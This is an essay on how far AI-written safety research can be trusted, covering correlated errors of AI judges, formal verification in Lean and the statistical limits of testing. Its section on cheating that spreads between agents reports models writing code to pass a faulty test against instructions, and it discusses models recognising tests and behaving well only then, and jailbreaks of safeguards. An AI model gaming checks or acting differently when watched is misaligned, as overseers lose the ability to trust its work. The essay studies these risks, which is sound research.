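Most of this argument rests on plausible mechanisms. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how strongly the errors in AI-written safety papers are correlated, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. One of the five reasons is also partly encouraging. If AI mistakes are unlike human ones, a study by people and a study by agents are less likely to share a fault, so a company gains more from having both.

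### Why splitting the question does not solve this

Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones and then combine the answers. Combining them is simple in a deductive argument, where the conclusion is true if every step is true. In a safety assessment, the answers to the easier questions are probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method combines them properly when they are related.

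Allowing for the chance that the shared assumption might be false, an unsafe model has a 36% chance of passing any one of the ten studies (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9). Suppose human judges examine the studies one at a time and always get this figure right. Each pass then favours safety by 0.9 to 0.36, or 2.5 to 1, and multiplying ten of these gives about 9,500 to 1. The right answer is still 10 to 1. The judges assessed each study correctly, but multiplying their results treats the studies as independent when all ten rely on the same assumption.

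A debater who knew about the shared assumption could help by raising it as an eleventh question. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique to look inside a model, but others may be unknown to everyone involved.

The smaller questions can also be hard. For example, experts could well disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately faulty model reveals about the next real model. Bowkis and colleagues still consider it useful to split a question if people judge the parts better than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in safety research.

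### How often models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared errors among models use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

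Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues found one pair, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. People would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that explains the pattern among models less easily.

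Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

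This matters for oversight because AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). All nine judges showed the same tendency after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, they would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

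A more direct measurement comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families judge the same questions. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main set of questions φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The first three rows of the table use questions about what follows from a short text, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In the last, the judge picks the better of two replies.

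| Questions | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent | Worth in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

On MNLI, all nine AI judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous agreement was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

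A few of these results may reflect ambiguous questions, where the majority view is only the more popular reading. But RewardBench has definite answers, and the panel did no better there. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the best available, and newer models could be either more similar to each other or less. None of the three studies covered long pieces of research, which can be wrong in many more ways.

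### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also come to share a fault by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most of the 17 experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

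The table shows results for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record, and a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
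| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that came next cheated anyway. They may have treated the cheat as permission or as a working method, since no honest solution could pass. Once the system had accepted the cheat, a warning helped much less, and 82% of agents still cheated.

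Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share at 12%.

The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But another group,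 using a different setting, had found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be rash to assume that any one company's models are immune.

All of this concerned programming problems with a single faulty test. If research agents behave similarly, ten studies from a team with a shared record could all contain the same shortcut. A company can prevent that by keeping the agents apart until they finish, but then they repeat each other's work and cannot build on each other's good ideas. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That is sensible for software, but a hard-to-check question has no hidden test that settles it.

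### Different models and mixed juries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the hope behind using several judges to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 proved the first theorem about how a group's accuracy depends on its size. If nine people each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time.

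Kohli found that pairs of judges from the same model family had only slightly more similar errors than pairs from different families, so choosing judges from different AI companies may do little to make their errors independent. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel of only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes, less than the full panel of nine. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

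Mixing different models is probably still better than asking one model repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 copies and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax copies. Its mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and it took three judgments instead of one. Judges chosen because they make different errors might do better, but choosing them requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows that for hard-to-check questions.

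Letting AI judges talk to each other can make their answers worse, because a judge in the minority may give up a correct answer. Carro and colleagues tested three-member panels that used a single model. Judges who were right but in the minority gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong and in the minority corrected theirs only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 19% and 26%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to either kind of panel.

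People are a more promising source of variety. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same questions were worth four to six independent votes. In debate, AI debaters can learn to steer an argument towards points that a particular judge tends to get wrong. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk from the AI Security Institute, proposes juries of people as a partial remedy. If jurors have different blind spots, debaters will find it harder to mislead most of them with the same point.

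Voudouris acknowledges that a jury makes the problem worse if the jurors share a blind spot. Suppose the debaters find a kind of question on which each juror has a 40% chance of being right. The nine-juror majority that raised accuracy from 70% to 90% would then lower it from 40% to 27%. Debaters trained to win have every reason to look for such questions.

There is little direct evidence on human juries for this purpose. A related paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata leaves open how varied jurors should be, whether they should confer, and how well people and AI would work together. Carro and colleagues tried mixed groups of one person and two AI models. The people's accuracy rose from 54% to 57% during the discussion, which could easily be chance. Simple voting by people did better in the same study. But a jury of nine takes nine times as much human work as a single judge, and the debate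 protocols with the best guarantees may already need a great many judgments.

### Drawing a map of what the studies share

A company can try to account for the ways its checks depend on each other instead of trying to make them independent. It can do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each claim has its own box, arrows show which claims affect which, and each box has a list of probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. For the ten studies, the diagram would have a box for whether the model is safe, a box for whether it can recognise tests, and arrows from both to every study. A computer could then work out that ten passes favour safety by 10 to 1.

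Bowkis and colleagues mention such networks as a technique from safety engineering that might help. The arithmetic is reliable, but the diagram contains only the connections someone has thought of. Each connection also needs a number, and the conclusion can depend almost entirely on those numbers. If the chance that the model can recognise tests is 10%, the odds are 10 to 1, but if it is 0.1%, they are nearly 1,000 to 1. Experts could disagree for a long time about which figure is right. The work also grows quickly, because a large body of research has many assumptions and any of them might affect many papers.

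A network can still show where more work would help. Suppose the company divides its ten studies into two groups of five, one that observes the model's behaviour and one that examines its internal activity. Each group relies on a different assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and the two assumptions are independent. Ten passes now favour safety by about 93 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. But it is hard to know that the assumptions are independent, because a model capable enough to recognise tests might also be capable of disguising its internal activity.

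### Relying on fewer, more decisive studies

A company could also base its decision on a few studies that people can examine closely. Fewer studies have fewer connections between them, and at the extreme a single experiment would settle the question. But even a decisive result can mislead if the study relies on a false assumption. If an unsafe model had only a 1% chance of passing a study, a pass would favour safety by 90 to 1. With a 10% chance that the study's main assumption is false, this falls to 9 to 1. However, reviewers can concentrate on that one assumption. If they reduce the chance that it is false to 1%, a pass favours safety by about 48 to 1, nearly five times the ratio from the ten weaker studies.

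If an agent picks the decisive studies out of thousands of papers, the company no longer has to combine thousands of related results. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that the company then has to trust the agent's choice. They suggest a variation in which an agent regularly carries out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a whole body of research. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the rest, and the first agent's score depends on how accurate the predictions are.

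People could read the new studies properly, but the scoring rewards the first agent for reproducing the conclusions of the earlier research, whether or not they are true. If a thousand papers all wrongly assumed that the model could not recognise a test, the new studies might predict their conclusions perfectly and repeat the mistake. The method would work only if having fewer studies to read gave reviewers enough time to notice such mistakes.

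## What formal verification settles and what it leaves open

Ten studies of a model can all pass because of one false assumption that nobody noticed. The author of a formal proof has to write down every assumption, and a computer then checks that the conclusion follows from them. The check removes doubt about the reasoning, but it covers only what the author wrote down.

### Certifying 17 million lines

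Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, a few axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether the author meant well.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It is 17 million lines long, so someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Nobody had to. In the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day, Lean's users and developers certified the proof after answering four questions:

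1. Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it there.
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not another? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
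4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw file. Using this file instead of the original code also meant that nothing malicious in the code could interfere with the checkers.

People still had to judge the statement, but it is short:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

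Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which Mathlib also defines. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier.

The checkers could have shared a fault, as panels of AI judges often do. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found many bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. He therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory is sound, as most of mathematics does.

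An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

### When the formal statement is the wrong one

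For most theorems, the statement is harder to check than it was for the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, contains what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Someone would probably notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

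*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. A well-known theorem says that, under certain conditions, a function has some point at least as high as every other point. If the translator reverses the order of "some point" and "every point", the statement becomes that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, 19% of the formal versions an AI produced differed in meaning from the original. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, whatever it means.

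Some statements depend on a lot of code. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable if an error in the definitions would probably have made the statement false, but the proof would not reveal an error that made the statement easier to prove.

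Verified code sometimes leaves out a paper's main theorem. This was true of about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw that the paper came with verified code could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been verified.

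Even experts often get formal statements wrong. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand, mostly from papers whose theorems were easiest to state in Lean. They reviewed each one thoroughly and then asked AI models to look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11. The models also found that seven of the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One theorem failed when a certain quantity was 1, because the logarithm of that quantity was then 0.

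Less than seven weeks after Browning and colleagues put the 50 statements on a public leaderboard, other teams had used AI to produce accepted proofs of 40 of them. Writing the statements had taken much longer. This suggests that writing the right statement may now take longer than proving it, although the comparison was not controlled, because people had written the statements by hand.

### When the written proof says something else

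Mathematicians usually read a written argument, not the Lean code that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, investigated whether a valid formal proof shows that the written argument is also correct. They started with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, so Lean accepted a valid proof of the claim even though the written proof was still wrong.

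They then examined OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. They compared parts of the paper with the Lean code by hand and also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. They describe two in detail. One concerns a limit on the size of a function and its derivatives, which measure how it changes:

written proof: size up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of the input up to m + 4 derivatives

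Lean proof: size up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of the input up to m + 5 derivatives

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of the input. The other discrepancy is in a limit on an effect of pressure. The Lean version of this limit uses a different argument and depends on an extra quantity, so it does not imply the paper's limit.

Bastounis and colleagues blame the way AI systems translate written proofs into Lean. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the code with the paper. If the written argument contains an error, the AI has to repair or replace that part before Lean will accept the code. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, and they do not show that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether it is, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem.

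*LeanSide* (2026) is a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). It was about ten times as likely to misrepresent a wrong step as a right one, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding mistakes. In 12 cases, it had fixed a small mistake because the code would not compile otherwise, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

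Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether any given program stops. Like Turing's theorem, this result is about handling every possible case, so it does not show that any particular paper is hard to translate faithfully.

How much these differences matter depends on what the reader wants. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because of a Lean certificate is basically an appeal to authority, and that mathematicians should still convince themselves. A company that wants secure software may not need to understand the proof, but it does need to read the formal statement, because an AI's plain-language explanation could describe a stronger result than the one it proved.

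### Proofs about AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring guarantees of this kind to AI safety. Their approach has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a proven limit on the risk, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

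For an AI that manages an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power flows when the AI opens or closes a switch. The specification might be that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier would have to show that the AI's actions never overload a line, whatever demand the world model allows for.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure. Test results are also weak evidence about real use if the AI can tell when it is being tested, as in the fifty honesty experiments. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The example supports the use of theory more strongly than the use of formal proof, since engineers reached that rate without proving that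 any bridge would stand.

### A login and an honest model

Some safety properties are easy to specify. A company might want nobody to enter an account without the right credentials, which it could write as

for every sequence of inputs, if the system opens account A, it has already received valid credentials for A.

A proof would cover every possible sequence, including those no tester would think of. Software companies already verify related properties. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, so engineers still test whether the real software agrees with the model by running both on the same inputs.

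The login proof would not cover a thief with a stolen password, because the stolen credentials are valid. If the company also wants to keep thieves out, its specification is incomplete. One reader of the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* pointed out that what people want, what they say they want and what someone else writes in Lean can all differ.

Honesty is much harder to specify. The company might begin with "the model never asserts anything it believes to be false". It would then have to define assertion, since a model can write a story in which a character lies without being dishonest itself, and define belief in terms of the billions of numbers that make up the model. Dalrymple and colleagues list truthfulness among the properties people may want to specify, but acknowledge that even harm is hard to define formally in general.

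The company could instead choose a property that is easier to define, such as

for every question and any two file names, the model gives the same answer.

A proof that the model meets this specification would completely rule out the effect of the file name scheming_test.py. But a model that told the same lie under every file name would meet it too. The model might also recognise tests by some other clue, which the specification would cover only if the company had thought of it. In either case, the proof would be correct, but the company could still be wrong about the model's honesty.

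### Moving the problem into the model of the world

Andrew Dickson objects that proving something about a mathematical model does not prove it about the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but that did not guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a short circuit stopping the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting state of a complex system to predict what it will do.

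Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a developer proves that an AI is safe according to a world model and a specification, Hatfield-Dodds says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because the developer still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

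He also considers AI models, even those with only a few billion parameters, far too large for today's verification tools. Researchers could simplify the task by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but their conclusions would then not apply to the real model. He supports using AI to write verified software, but does not think this can replace making general AI systems safe. Companies will still want general systems where these work better than conventional programs.

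Both critics use the example of a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson does not expect to see such a machine, or a chatbot with a proof that it will never misinform anyone.

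### Designing a system that can be verified

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers several of these objections. The AI would propose actions rather than act on the world directly, and the verifier would check each action before it took effect. Nobody would then have to prove a theorem about billions of parameters, which largely removes Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size.

The world model can also be accurate without being exact. For instance, it might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. If the temperature always stays below that limit, a proof based on it is sound, even though nobody can predict the exact temperature. The post suggests handling viruses with similar caution. Scientists would forbid any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell, rather than simulate a whole human body. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

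A cautious model makes the calculation easier, but someone still has to show that it is cautious enough. If a virus could enter cells in a way that the model leaves out, a dangerous sequence would pass the proof. The post replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can examine them. That is an advantage over an unstated assumption shared by ten studies, but everyone could still examine an explicit assumption and wrongly accept it.

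Dickson describes a choice between rough estimates and proofs that nothing can go wrong. The post argues that there are levels of assurance in between, all of which depend on the world model.

| Kind of guarantee | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something never happens | Two parts of a machine never run at the same time | The world model |
| Proven limit on a probability | There is at most a 1% chance that a part gets hotter than 15°C | The world model, and the 1% may happen |
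| Estimate that would become reliable with enough computing | The current estimate of the limit is 1% | The world model, and the estimate itself |

The designers can also reduce how much they have to prove by pairing the grid's AI with a simple backup controller that they understand well. Before the AI acts, the verifier checks whether the backup could still return the grid to safety over the next two steps. If not, the backup takes over. The designers then have to prove which states the backup can recover from, but not that the AI runs the grid well or has the goal of keeping it safe. The proof applies only while the grid stays close enough to their model.

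A monitor can compare the grid's behaviour with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if they differ. This should catch many errors in the model, provided they show up before the damage is done. The backup also makes short-term guarantees more useful. Dickson expects any guarantee to last only a short time, but the verifier can repeat its check before every action.

A chatbot can fall back on declining to answer, but the verifier would still have to recognise a lie before it reached the user, which requires the missing definition of honesty. The post concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It predicts better results where the science is well understood, such as in electricity grids and supply chains.

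A company can still rely less on its model being honest. It could prove that the model cannot open customer records without credentials, even if the model is dishonest. But a dishonest model might persuade an employee to give it a password, and opening the records with that password would satisfy the specification.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the labor required was by itself enough to rule out most formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). It was about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI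 model verify their own papers.

Checking a large proof still takes substantial computing resources. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such a machine is expensive for one person, but an AI company can easily afford it. Companies can now consider verifying software that would once have taken specialists years to verify, including the programs that restrict what an AI can do.

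AI can also help with formal statements, and it found 11 mistakes that Browning and colleagues had missed. But those models could compare each statement with a published theorem, and the researchers could ask the papers' authors what they had meant. Honesty, by contrast, has no agreed definition for an AI to translate. An AI could suggest definitions and find cases where they give absurd results, but people would still have to decide which one they wanted.

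Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in describing the world and specifying what is safe. The results of 2026 fit that view, and also support the hope, expressed in the reply to him, that AI would soon make verification much less laborious. Electricity grids should benefit from this because engineers can already describe much of how a grid works.

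When proofs are easier to produce, people also have more statements to check. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that rushing to formalise everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. The same haste could be worse in AI safety. An AI that can quickly try thousands of designs against a flawed specification is more likely to find one that satisfies it but is unsafe, and Lean would accept the proof.

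## How far testing can replace proof in safety work

Nobody can prove that a model is honest without an agreed definition of honesty, so a company has to test it instead. Passing a test can give good reason to believe the model is honest without proving it, just as scientists reasonably accept many theories that nobody has proved. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether the test would have detected dishonesty if there had been any.

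### What a pass is worth

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that no number of successful tests can prove a general theory, although a single failure can refute it. He also denied that passing tests makes a theory probable, because a general law covers unlimited cases and any set of observations is a negligible share of them. Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to refute it, a term that describes how the theory has performed so far and does not predict how it will perform in future.

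A company deciding whether to release a model needs to predict how it will behave, though. Popper advised acting on the best-tested theory available. Critics such as Wesley Salmon replied that this makes no sense unless past tests are some guide to the future.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's emphasis on trying to refute a claim and worked out how to judge whether an attempt was serious. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that it would very probably have exposed a fault in the claim if there were one. The fifty honesty experiments were not severe, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would have passed them too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants safety researchers to adopt the same standard and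 treat "this model is safe" as a conjecture to attack. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a model fails are more informative than its overall score of 99.9%.

Bayes' rule shows how much severity matters. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a serious fault, and that a model without the fault always passes. If the test catches a share d of faulty models, then

chance of a fault after a pass = 0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8)

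| Share of faulty models the test catches | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

A model that passes five different tests, each of which catches half of faulty models, would have only a 0.8% chance of being faulty, provided that the tests miss faults for unrelated reasons.

Mayo would not do this calculation, because she objects to assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Her objection is partly justified here, since the 20% is a guess. Starting at 50% instead would give a 4.8% chance of a fault after a pass on the test that catches 95%. The detection rate d is easier to investigate, for example by planting faults, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

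Navaie warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than an honest one, which is possible. Suppose an honest model makes a careless false statement in 1% of experiments, while a deceptive model recognises tests and takes care never to make one. The honest model would have only a 61% chance of completing fifty experiments without a false statement, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of deception, about 1.7 times as likely from the deceptive model as from the honest one.

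### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

Testers can also estimate how often a model fails. If it fails in a share p of cases, and testers pick n cases at random, the chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the model has no failures in n trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
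|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even if the fifty honesty experiments had been a fair sample of the model's use, the model could still lie in up to about 6% of cases. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them failed. At a rate of one in a million, a model that had ten million conversations a day would still fail about ten times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were small lies, but not if they involved helping someone build a weapon.

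Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In commercial aviation, the design target for a catastrophic failure is less than one per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot confirm a rate that low. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years.

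Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions of a program, so that one could compensate for another's error. This works well if the versions fail independently, but they found that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. For that person, roughly,

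chance that it runs for another s hours without failing = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion. To be confident about the next billion hours, engineers would have to test for at least that long or have very strong reasons to trust the program before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development methods or experience with similar programs could give them reasons that strong.

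Regulators approve safety-critical software in airliners largely on the basis of how engineers developed and checked it, without measuring a failure rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. The software's good safety record came later, from years of flying in which engineers investigated accidents and corrected faults.

The number of trials is less of an obstacle for a chatbot than for an aircraft. A company can run three million short conversations quickly, although three million trials of an agent that works for a day would be very expensive. Making the trials representative is harder. Navaie points out that the range of inputs a general AI system can receive is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover it. A random sample of this month's conversations will contain few of next year's uses. It may also contain no case in which the model could do great damage unnoticed,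 and three million clean trials would then be almost no evidence of how the model would act in such a case.

Navaie compares safety testing to clinical trials. Trials cannot include every kind of patient, just as safety tests cannot cover every case, but claims about drugs are more reliable when they have been tested in trials.

### Searching for failures

Testers can find rare failures much sooner by searching deliberately than by trying prompts at random. If one prompt in a million makes a model misbehave, random testing takes a million attempts on average to find one. A tester who notices that the model misbehaves more often when a request is part of a story can try variations on that idea, and may find a failure within an afternoon. Fluri and colleagues saw the same advantage in searching for contradictions in a chess program's ratings.

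The AI Security Institute employs people to attack AI systems. Among other things, they look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

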